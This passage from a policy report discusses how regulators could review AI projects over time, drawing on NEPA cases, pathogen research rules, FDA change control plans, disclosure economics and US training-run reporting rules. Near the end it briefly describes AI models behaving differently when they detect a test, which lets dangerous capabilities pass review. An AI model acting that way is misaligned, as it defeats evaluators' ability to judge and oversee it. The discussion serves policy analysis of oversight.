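- How much meaningful information already exists about its effects, and about the alternatives and theirs?
- How far is the programme making commitments that nobody can reverse, and closing off other options?
- How severe will the environmental effects be if the technology succeeds?

The Commission's own papers counted against it on all four. The Commission had a detailed schedule running to 1980 and predicted that by 2000 breeder reactors would match the country's entire generating capacity at the time of the case. It had prepared a cost-benefit analysis that looked beyond 2000, so Wright saw no reason why it couldn't make environmental forecasts of similar quality. It admitted that spending on the breeder had slowed work on other technologies. It expected the country to have produced about 600,000 cubic feet of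 concentrated radioactive waste by 2000.

Wright added a procedural rule that may be more useful than the test. Agencies with long research programmes should check regularly, perhaps every year, whether a statement is due. If they decide it isn't, they should give their reasons.

The Commission's forecasts were badly wrong. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1983, and the United States never built a commercial fleet of breeders. An official who relies on a developer's predictions, as Wright did, also adopts the developer's optimism. Relying on the predictions did little harm here because they only triggered a duty to write a report, but it would have mattered more if they had triggered a ban.

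Wright also wanted the statement to be public. He quoted a commentator's complaint that "small closed circles of experts" with a stake in a technology were deciding which risks everyone else should bear. Critics could make the same complaint about confidential review of AI projects, even if government officials take part.

### What Kleppe changed

Three years later, in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court cut back this approach. Environmental groups wanted a single impact statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of four states. The appeals court in Washington had used a four-part test almost identical to Wright's. It thought federal agencies were "contemplating" a regional plan and might soon have to prepare an impact statement on it.

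The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It found nothing in the statute about balancing factors and held that an agency needs a final statement only when it makes a recommendation or report on an actual proposal. There was no regional plan, so nobody could predict how much mining would occur or analyse its effects. The effects of a single mine or of the new national programme for leasing coal land could be analysed, because each was a "specific action of known dimensions".

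Programme-wide review survived, but only for programmes that an agency has proposed. Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) concluded that the Court had undercut attempts to bring environmental concerns deeper into policy making. In 1979, the Court held in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* that an agency's budget requests are not proposals for legislation, which removed one of the two grounds for Wright's decision.

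Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, objected that courts could now step in only after an agency had made its decision. He argued that ordering an environmental impact statement that late invites the agency to justify what it has already decided. The majority replied that agencies must still consider the environment while they develop a proposal, although no court could make them start the statement early.

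A voluntary AI scheme avoids the dispute in *Kleppe* because the developer chooses when to talk, but a compulsory scheme needs a trigger that a court can recognise. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but a court could recognise a compute threshold more easily than a phrase like "when a dangerous project is under consideration".

### Tiering

Agencies handle large programmes partly through tiering. They first review the programme as a whole, including general policy choices and the combined effects of many projects. Later reviews refer back to the first review and cover only what is specific to each project. With coal, for example, a national review might consider how much land to lease, and a later one might examine the water supply around one mine.

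In 2023, Congress amended the U.S. Code to let an agency rely on a programme-wide analysis for five years without reviewing it again, as long as the analysis was open to judicial review and no substantial new circumstances or information bear on how serious the harm could be. After five years, the agency must re-evaluate the analysis and its assumptions. The Department of Veterans Affairs allows officials to define the scope of a broad review by "stage of technological development", which is close to what a reviewer of AI projects would need.

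The procedure now varies more between agencies. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its general regulations in February 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, agencies must still follow the Act and their own procedures.

For Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, tiering would work much like the topical reports used for reactors, but it could cover security and rules for internal use as well as testing methods. Larkfield might train several generations of models in five years, so most of the protection would come from the exception for new information. That exception works only if somebody notices the information and passes it on.

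### Experiments on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make a virus or bacterium more dangerous to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause initially affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later let ten of them continue.

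In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review framework. Funding agencies were to refer proposed research to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services if they reasonably expected it to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The panel weighed the risks and benefits before the agency released any money.

Only three proposals had reached the panel by early 2023, according to official accounts. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) describes the number as "a handful" and reports that the panel let almost all of them proceed unmodified. It also points out that the NIH and other funders chose which experiments the panel saw. The count alone doesn't show whether few proposals were dangerous or few dangerous ones reached the panel. The second possibility is harder to rule out because the agency deciding on referral also wanted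 to fund the work.

A deeper criticism is that officials studied the proposal, while the hazard may appear only once the experiment is under way. For example, in 2016 the NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, continue experiments on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, on the condition that researchers stop and tell the agency if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this right away as its grant required. EcoHealth answered that it had reported the data in 2018. The NIH also said that the viruses were too genetically different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have become it. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five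 years.

The NIH had foreseen that approving the proposal would not be enough and had set a numerical limit, but a limit is of little use unless someone checks the results against it at the time. Years later, the two sides ended up arguing about whether anyone had reported a worrying result.

### The 2025 order and its replacement policy

In 2024 the US government issued a new policy to oversee two kinds of research under a single system: work that others could misuse, and work on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The two had previously been supervised separately. Institutions prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise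 or replace the policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the research could also seriously harm society. Projects that might produce such an outcome go to a single independent review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days.

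The word "achieves" matters a great deal. A project that was eligible for funding when it began can become ineligible because of a result that nobody intended. The policy therefore continues to apply after approval:

1. Before applying, the lead scientist states in writing whether the work could fall under the definition. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the answers that say it doesn't.
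2. If the funder is considering a flagged project, the scientist and a committee at the institution prepare a full risk assessment and a plan to prevent the banned outcomes.
3. Once the work is funded, the committee checks at least yearly that the scientist is following the plan and that it still makes sense.
4. If the risk increases, the scientist stops and notifies the committee and the funder. If the work may now meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify them within 24 hours.

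A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a development can lose current funding and up to five years of future funding. This penalty deters universities, but it is a weaker deterrent for companies that take no federal money, and the government only encourages those companies to follow similar procedures. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that a working group will explore further rules, including for privately funded research.

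Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured tighter control, worries that officials could apply the vague wording too loosely or too severely. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Agencies had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A handful of projects had gone to review under the 2017 framework over several years. The danger of the research can hardly have changed that much, so most of the difference probably comes from the definition and who applies it.

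NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps those flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. In one passage the policy itself gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, and in another it gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

### Medical software that changes after approval

The FDA has an easier version of the problem. A company may want to retrain an AI-enabled device after it reaches hospitals, and under the ordinary rules a significant change needs a new application. In December 2022 Congress authorised the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes the plan covers, in the way the plan prescribes, without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and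 reissued it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications states which specific changes the company expects to make, how often, and whether they will be the same on all devices or adapted to each hospital. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update to users. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the changes might interact.

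Suppose a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans catches 90% of strokes and wrongly flags 8% of healthy patients. Under its plan, the company may retrain the program on new scans and release the new version if it does at least as well on both measures when tested on cases kept separate from the training data. If a retrained version catches 94% of strokes but wrongly flags 11% of healthy patients, some hospitals might prefer it, but the company can't release it under the plan because it does worse on the second measure.

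The plan could also cover scans from another manufacturer's machine, if the company had described that change and how it would test it. It could not allow the program to start recommending treatment, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. Significant changes outside the plan, or to the plan itself, normally need a new application. When a rival device seeks clearance by comparison with this one, the FDA uses the version it originally reviewed, not later updates. Otherwise a series of small changes could gradually shift the standard.

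This approach depends on the device having a narrow purpose and a measurable error rate. Larkfield could write a similar plan for retraining its model to answer coding questions more accurately. It would struggle to write one for a general model's cyber capabilities, because retraining for one purpose can produce abilities that no one listed, and a passing score on the listed tests would provide little information about them.

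### The timing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why technology is hard to control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

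Wright had made much the same point about research programmes, but he looked for the right moment to review them. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies and designs that are cheap to correct, and watching closely for mistakes.

Some invented numbers show why a single review does poorly. Suppose Larkfield's project contains a hidden hazard. Before training, officials have a 10% chance of spotting it, but Larkfield can still redirect all its spending. Halfway through, the chance is 50% and half the money is still uncommitted. Near the end, the chance is 90%, with a tenth of the money left. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of the budget that Larkfield can, on average, still redirect because of the review:

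Start: 0.10 × 100% = 10%
Middle: 0.50 × 50% = 25%
End: 0.90 × 10% = 9%

Reviewing at all three points works better than reviewing at any one of them. If each later review catches everything an earlier one would have caught, the total is 10% + (0.40 × 50%) + (0.40 × 10%) = 34%. The figures leave out the cost of the extra reviews, and money is only a rough measure of influence. Larkfield could still decide not to release a finished model, so a late review of a release may be worth more than 9%, though it would do nothing about harm the model had already caused inside the company.

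### Three tools for open-ended work

Officials can use **stage gates**, which divide the work into steps and require a review before each new one. Tiering is similar in that an agency reviews a programme first and individual projects later. For Larkfield, the gates might come before pre-training, before staff get access to the model and before outsiders do. In a non-binding consultation, Larkfield would promise only to consult at each gate, not to wait for approval. Gates work badly when stages overlap, as they often do in AI, because engineers may begin the next step before the review of the last one ends.

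The FDA's plans and the EcoHealth grant both rely on pre-agreed limits on change. The developer can work freely within the limits and has to return to the reviewer if it crosses one, which spares both sides many unnecessary meetings. But the limits cover only changes that somebody anticipated, and the EcoHealth dispute suggests that even a precise numerical limit needs prompt checking.

Recurring updates deal better with surprises. The developer reports on fixed dates whether or not it thinks anything important has happened, as pathogen researchers do each year and as Wright wanted agencies to do. A year between reports is too long for AI, and even monthly reports could leave a hazard unreported for almost a month, so it makes sense to also require developers to report certain events at once, as the 24-hour rule does for pathogens. Officials also need enough time and knowledge to read frequent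 reports.

| | Defined-project review | Stage gates | Pre-agreed limits on change | Recurring updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes first | The final design, scope and end date | The next stage, and the evidence needed to go further | The changes it may make and the tests they must pass | The present state of the work and its known risks |
| When officials look again | When the developer files an important change | Before each new stage | When a change crosses a limit or fails a test | On fixed dates and after specified events |
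| Where it works best | The project will stay much as described | The stages are distinct, and the developer can afford to pause | Both sides can foresee and measure the likely changes | Officials can read each report and compare it with the last |
| Main weakness | The review becomes outdated as the project changes | Work runs ahead of the review | Nobody set a limit for the hazard that appears | A hazard appears between reports |
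| Example | An EU merger filing | Tiered environmental reviews | FDA change control plans | Yearly checks on pathogen research |

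## What makes a company disclose: economic models from 1981 to 2019

Stage gates, limits on change and regular updates all depend on the developer reporting what it finds. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a company will do this voluntarily. Most of their models involve a seller and a buyer, or a manager and investors, but Larkfield's position is similar because it knows things that officials want to know and would rather report only the good news.

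### Why silence can look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the central result with boxes of apples. A shopper knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but can be vague, for example by labelling a box "at least six apples". A sensible shopper concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, the shopper assumes it is empty. So the seller does best to state the true number, even if it is low and the seller has no competitors.

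Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves much the same result for what he calls persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which evidence to show a decision-maker.

Suppose AI developers' models are spread evenly in risk from 0 to 1, and officials know that every developer has measured its own model's risk. If nobody disclosed anything, officials would assume each model had the average risk, 0.5. Developers with less risky models would then disclose. The remaining models would average 0.75, so developers with models between 0.5 and 0.75 would disclose too, raising the average for the rest to 0.875. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until everyone has disclosed except perhaps the developer with the riskiest model, for which disclosure makes no difference.

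The result depends on several assumptions:

- Officials can cheaply check what the developer tells them, and lying doesn't pay. In merger control, fines for misleading filings help with this.
- The developer has a result, and officials know it has one. Milgrom points out that his proof needs the buyer to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
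- Both sides agree on which results are good, and the developer always wants officials to think its model is safer.
- Officials assume the worst about anything missing, and the developer expects them to.
- Officials can absorb everything the developer sends.

Milgrom also drops the last assumption and considers a buyer who can take in only a few findings. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. If Larkfield ran 40 tests and officials had time to study five, Larkfield would give them the best five. Officials would know that the other 35 results were no better, but not how bad the worst one was.

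Grossman assumes that the seller will never deal with the buyer again, which he says gives the seller the strongest reason to hide things. Larkfield would probably meet the same officials with each new model, so it has a reputation to protect and may be more candid than Grossman's seller.

### When officials can't tell whether anyone ran the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any news. Jiang's Duke University lecture slides, *Module 4* (2025), show how this uncertainty stops the unravelling. Some managers are silent because they know nothing, so investors can't be sure that silence means bad news, and managers who do have bad news can hide it by staying silent too.

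Returning to the AI developers, let q be the share that have no test result. Suppose the others disclose only if their risk is below some level t. The silent developers then consist of two groups that officials cannot tell apart. Developers with no result are a share q of the total, and their average risk is 1/2. Developers hiding a result are a share (1 − q)(1 − t), and because their risks lie between t and 1, they average (1 + t)/2. The average risk of a silent developer is therefore:

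A = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)(1 − t)]

A developer whose risk is exactly t does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t must equal A. Substituting t for A and multiplying out gives:

(1 − q)t² − 2t + 1 = 0

The solution that lies between 0 and 1 is:

t = (1 − √q) ÷ (1 − q) = 1 ÷ (1 + √q)

For every 100 developers, the formula gives these results:

| Share with no result (q) | Disclosure threshold (t) | Developers with no result | Developers that disclose | Developers that hide a result |
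|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 50 | 29 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 10 | 68 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When the share of developers with a result rises from half to 90%, many more disclose, but the number hiding a result barely changes. Even when only one developer in 100 has no result, the nine with the riskiest models can hide theirs, because outsiders can't tell which of the ten silent developers has nothing to disclose.

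Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers may release information showing that matters are not as bad as feared. Doing so also reveals that they had been withholding it. A leak or an accident at Larkfield could prompt similar disclosures, but by then officials would have lost the advantage of an early review.

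A promise to share results is therefore weak if officials can't tell whether Larkfield has any, because Larkfield can keep the promise and say nothing. A commitment to run named tests by set dates, and to report whether it ran them, would fix this. Officials would know which developers had tested, and could treat a refusal to show the results as bad news. The commitment works only if someone can check it, for instance by examining computer logs or having an outside laboratory run the test.

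Officials also need to know how many times the developer ran each test. Suppose a dangerous model passes an unreliable test 30% of the time. If Larkfield runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) make a related point in *Research and the Approval Process*. When a company keeps its results private but can prove any result it chooses to show, their conclusions hold only if the official can see how long the research lasted.

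People may also be worse at spotting selective evidence than these models assume. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which one participant could choose a favourable sample and another judged the outcome. The participants who chose samples behaved much as theory predicted, but the judges departed from it significantly. Officials who know that a company can select its evidence might still fail to discount it correctly.

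### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

A developer that must disclose every test result may prefer not to test. Suppose, in the example above, that the law requires disclosure but not testing, and everyone obeys. Officials estimate an untested model's risk at 0.5 and a tested model's at its true level, which also averages 0.5. A developer that cares only about officials' opinion would gain nothing, on average, by paying for the test.

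Without the duty, a developer gains from testing even though the test makes no model safer. When half of developers have no result, officials estimate a silent developer's risk at 0.59. A developer that tests can show a result below 0.59 and hide a higher one, so officials estimate its risk at 0.41 on average, a reduction of about 0.17.

The disincentive is therefore not a general argument against a duty to disclose. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers. Buyers may need the freedom to stay silent, because without it they might not look for information that is useful to society. An oil company, for example, has less reason to survey a farmer's land if it must reveal what it finds before buying. Shavell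 also distinguishes information that only provides foreknowledge from information that can raise a thing's value. A test that lets Larkfield repair a fault provides the second kind, so it can be worth running even if Larkfield must disclose the result.

An AI developer is more like a seller than a buyer. In an ordinary sale, though, the buyer bears most of the risk and pays less for a doubtful product, whereas a dangerous AI model can harm people who never dealt with its developer. Too little testing is therefore probably a bigger worry than too much. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, a duty to disclose no longer gives the best outcome, and a voluntary rule does better under certain conditions. Larkfield's engineers, for example, will often suspect that a model is good at breaking into networks before anyone measures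 it, and the developers who suspect the worst have the most reason not to test.

Requiring developers to run tests as well as disclose the results solves much of this problem, because they can no longer avoid a bad result by not testing. But officials then have to decide in advance which tests to require, and developers may still avoid looking for dangers those tests don't cover.

### Who controls the research, and who can commit to a standard

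Henry and Ottaviani study what happens when a company pays for research and an official decides whether to approve the product. The company wants approval whether or not the product is safe. As results arrive, both sides revise their estimate of the chance that it is safe. The company can keep testing, apply for approval or give up.

Suppose the official values the release of a safe model at 1 and counts the release of a dangerous one as a loss of 4. If the model is safe with probability p, the expected value of approving it is p − 4(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.8. If the official had to decide immediately, they would approve the model when they were more than 80% confident that it was safe.

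Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements and link each to a period in American drug regulation:

- The company can apply only once, and the official must say yes or no. The company stops testing the moment confidence reaches 80%. Companies had roughly this much control in the early 1900s, when doctors could judge a drug's evidence but couldn't demand more.
- The official can keep asking for more research, as the FDA could after 1938. Since the company pays, the official holds out for more than 80%, perhaps 95%. The company sees how far it has to go and gives up sooner when early results are poor.
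- The official commits to a standard before the research begins, as the FDA could after 1962. The best choice is lower than the 95% the official would otherwise demand, perhaps 90%, because the company then keeps testing for longer.

Both sides do better when the official can commit than when the official can keep asking for more. Whether commitment is also better than company control depends partly on how expensive research is. If research is free and delay does no harm, commitment by the official leads to no mistakes, while company control lets through too many harmful products. If research is expensive enough, company control can be better for society, because an official who ignores the company's costs and profits demands too much. That conclusion assumes the evaluator cares about all the harm, which an AI developer's customers might not do if the victims were other people.

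The company needs approval in all three arrangements, but not in a voluntary AI consultation. Officials' opinion therefore affects Larkfield's testing only if the officials have other powers or if customers and insurers care what they think.

Commitment by officials is still valuable in early review of AI projects. Officials whose views aren't binding can keep adding questions, and a developer that expects this may stop bringing them difficult results. Before training, officials could instead say which tests they want and what scores would worry them, and keep to that unless something important changed. They could still judge the finished model either way, just as the FDA can agree to the design of a trial without promising to approve the drug.

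### Leaks, rivals and liability

Disclosure usually carries risks. A file on Larkfield's model could leak or help a competitor catch up, and after an accident it could become evidence in court that Larkfield had known of the danger. Jiang describes a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which a manager discloses only news good enough to outweigh the harm of disclosing it. Everyone in this model knows that the manager has news, but some news stays hidden because silence no longer implies that the news is the worst possible.

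The same uniform risks give a simple formula. Let c be the cost of disclosing and w the amount a developer loses if officials raise their estimate of its risk from 0 to 1. All developers have a result, and those with a risk above t stay silent, so officials put a silent developer at (1 + t)/2. A developer exactly at t does equally well either way:

w × t + c = w × (1 + t)/2, so t = 1 − 2c/w

If c is 0.1 and w is 1, then t is 0.8 and the riskiest fifth of developers do not disclose. If confidentiality halves the cost c, t rises to 0.9 and only the riskiest tenth do not disclose.

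Making a scheme non-binding can lower the cost of disclosure, since a bad result triggers no automatic ban, but it also lowers w, because less depends on what officials think. If w falls to 0.5 and c stays at 0.1, t drops to 0.6, and two-fifths of developers stay silent. If confidentiality then halves c, t returns to 0.8. A confidential, non-binding scheme may therefore produce no more disclosure than a binding one without confidentiality.

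Confidentiality also does little to reduce some of the risks of disclosure. A government that promises to keep a company's secrets from rivals can still use what it learns, unless it also promises to limit that use. Separately, a court may order the company to hand over its own copies of the information.

### Do officials grow lenient?

Officials who repeatedly meet the same company in private may come to share its views. This is a mild form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. The best-known general account, George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Confidential talks are particularly exposed to this risk because rivals and campaigners cannot see whether the advice is becoming more lenient. Large companies can also afford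 to attend more meetings, and critics have complained that the 2026 US framework favours them.

Officials may also have a legitimate reason to relax their standard. Henry and Ottaviani describe a 2017 model by Andrew McClellan in which the official can change the standard as results come in. In the model, the best policy is to lower it after enough bad news, because otherwise the company would give up on research that might still be useful. An outsider who saw only the lower standard could easily mistake this for regulatory capture.

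Some of the better evidence comes from banking. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), compared federal and state supervisors who take turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Neither chose its banks, so the comparison avoids much of the selection problem that affects studies of early drug advice. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often, and banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient. The study found no sign that supervisors' hopes of a job in banking explained the difference. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and they had fewer resources. Both groups dealt with the banks repeatedly, so the study can't show that contact itself makes supervisors lenient.

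The prospect of a job in industry can even make officials tougher. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that, on the whole, those who left for firms that defend companies had been more aggressive enforcers. Winning difficult cases makes a lawyer attractive to such firms. Long contact with a regulator does not always end in approval either, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused Oklo's application after years of talks.

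Defenders of early contact reply that officials who never talk to developers may not understand the technology well enough to ask hard questions. Officials can keep the contact and limit the risk by taking some precautions: a second team that has not met the company can read the file, staff can rotate among the companies they review, and an inspector or legislative committee can examine the written advice later. These precautions need experts, and a small office may have too few to form a second team.

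### When the developer doesn't know either

Grossman's seller has counted the apples, but Larkfield may run every test honestly and still not know how dangerous its model is. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 20 dangerous ones and 810 safe ones pass. A model that passes therefore still has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, and disclosing the result in full can't reduce that chance.

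A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught behave well during it, 60 dangerous models pass instead of 20. The chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to about 6.9%, but Larkfield's report looks the same. The commitment to named tests can make this worse, because developers may train models to do well on tests they know are coming. Officials could keep some tests secret until the model is ready, but the developer could not then commit to running them by name.

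The assumption that both sides agree on what counts as good news is also doubtful. More apples are always better for the shopper, but a high score for finding software flaws worries a safety official and may attract customers who want to repair their own systems. Larkfield might boast of this ability to investors and play it down to the government. Officials can catch some of this by comparing what a company tells them with what it tells the market.

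Grossman considered products whose quality nobody can check before the sale. He argued that a seller who knows a car is sound can offer a warranty, and that buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. Larkfield could similarly promise to compensate people its model harms. That promise would be believable for small losses, but much less so for a disaster that cost more than Larkfield was worth, since the company could not pay.

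## US proposals and rules for reporting training runs, 2023 to 2025

Officials can interpret a developer's silence more easily if the law says what the developer must report and when. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make companies report their largest training runs, including planned ones. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, before the department had finished writing permanent rules.

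### What Executive Order 14110 required

Section 4.2 of the order covered companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

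Nobody can apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order also set a compute threshold. Until the department chose other criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In 2024 the department thought all or virtually all models in use fell below the 10²⁶ threshold.

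The Commerce Department's later proposal in the Federal Register (2024) lists what these companies had to disclose:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, and how they protected them
- how the model performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done about the results

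Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure that industry can supply the armed forces. The Act lets the President demand information from companies, including for studies of American industry's capabilities. The department argued that makers of military equipment and security software already used AI, so officials needed to know which models were coming, how reliable they were, and whether enemies could steal or misuse them. Section 4.2 did not let officials stop a training run.

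The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, collected the first answers through a compulsory survey in January 2024. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The existing rules required companies to answer only when the bureau issued a survey, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024). The bureau proposed automatic quarterly reports instead. American companies and people in the United States would have had to report if they were carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. The rule would also have covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these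 thresholds.

The notification itself would have been only an email identifying the activity, due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions on the subjects in the order, and could have added others. A company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to resubmit any answers the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to reply to any request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing to the bureau.

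The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing confidential information that companies report under it unless the President decides that withholding the information would harm the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the material "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

Under the draft rule, companies would have notified the government and answered follow-up questions. The rule did not provide for officials to tell a company what they thought of its plan, or for the company to ask, though the company might have guessed their concerns from the questions.

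### What Larkfield would have reported

Suppose the rule had taken effect by April 2025, when Larkfield had already decided to begin its 100-day pre-training run on 1 September.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Larkfield reports the planned run, because it starts within six months |
| 25 April | The bureau sends its questions (an assumed date) |
| 25 May | Larkfield's answers are due; they can cover plans, security and ownership, but there is no model to test |
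| 15 July | Larkfield reports the planned run again |
| 1 September | Training starts |
| 15 October | Larkfield reports a run in progress |
| 23 November | The run crosses 10²⁶ operations |
| 9 December | Pre-training ends |
| 15 January 2026 | Larkfield reports the completed run, and the bureau can ask for test results |

Officials would have had four and a half months' notice, enough time to ask useful questions. Larkfield would not have had to report its chips. The training run's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days average about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ per second. If the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical maximum, that maximum was about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly a third of the reporting threshold for clusters.

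A company that made its plans later could have given much less notice. If it decided on 20 April to start a similar run on 1 May, its first report would have been due on 15 July, day 76 of the run. Even if the bureau had sent questions the same day, the answers would have been due on 14 August, six days after training ended. Few companies could organise such a run in eleven days, but one that already had the chips might decide to expand a smaller run.

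The draft rule also handled later training badly, because it didn't say whether to add separate runs together. It defined training to include fine-tuning, but the reporting duty applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold. Larkfield's rival planned 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and then added 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. It could have argued that these were two runs, both too small to report.

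Larkfield might also have made its most important discovery too late to include in its answers to the bureau. Suppose it answered the bureau's questions in February 2026 and discovered in March that the model was unexpectedly good at breaking into networks. If it planned no new run above the reporting threshold, the draft rule required it in April only to confirm that it had no such activity, and the bureau would send questions only if Larkfield reported activity. The bureau's explanation of the rule mentioned reporting changes to earlier information, so the bureau may have meant to cover this case. Even then, Larkfield could have waited until 15 April to report the discovery.

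### Objections and revocation

Several objectors thought the government was asking for too much. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for less regulation, argued that the rule misused the Defense Production Act, burdened developers and threatened their proprietary information. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy institute, worried that centralised reporting would discourage people from contributing to open-source AI and slow its development. It asked the bureau to adjust the requirements for open-source models.

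The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked in its comment for the rule to go further, with broader quarterly reports, a registry of chips and a confidential channel for employees to report to the government (Chaudhry, 2024). The confidential channel would have addressed a serious weakness in the rule, which otherwise left officials with only the company's account of its internal tests.

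Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies for national defence, while the order used it to make AI safer. The government's own statements gave this legal objection some support. According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, the official in charge described the rule as part of a system for identifying new capabilities at the frontier of AI research. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the information would help ensure that models met strict standards of safety and reliability. That sounds more like safety regulation than a survey of military suppliers, although the armed forces also have reason to want reliable models.

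In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) study how American law might limit dangerous AI. They accept that the Act's powers to collect information might extend to reports of large training runs, but doubt that the Act could support limits on a model's release. A president who wanted a licensing scheme would therefore need a new law from Congress.

Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it. The proposed rule never took effect. LawAI, a legal research institute, had judged from the public comments that a lawsuit against the rule was unlikely, and that reporting would stay unless the next administration scrapped it. The separate testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the government in August 2024 did not depend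 on the rule.

### A proposal for full approval

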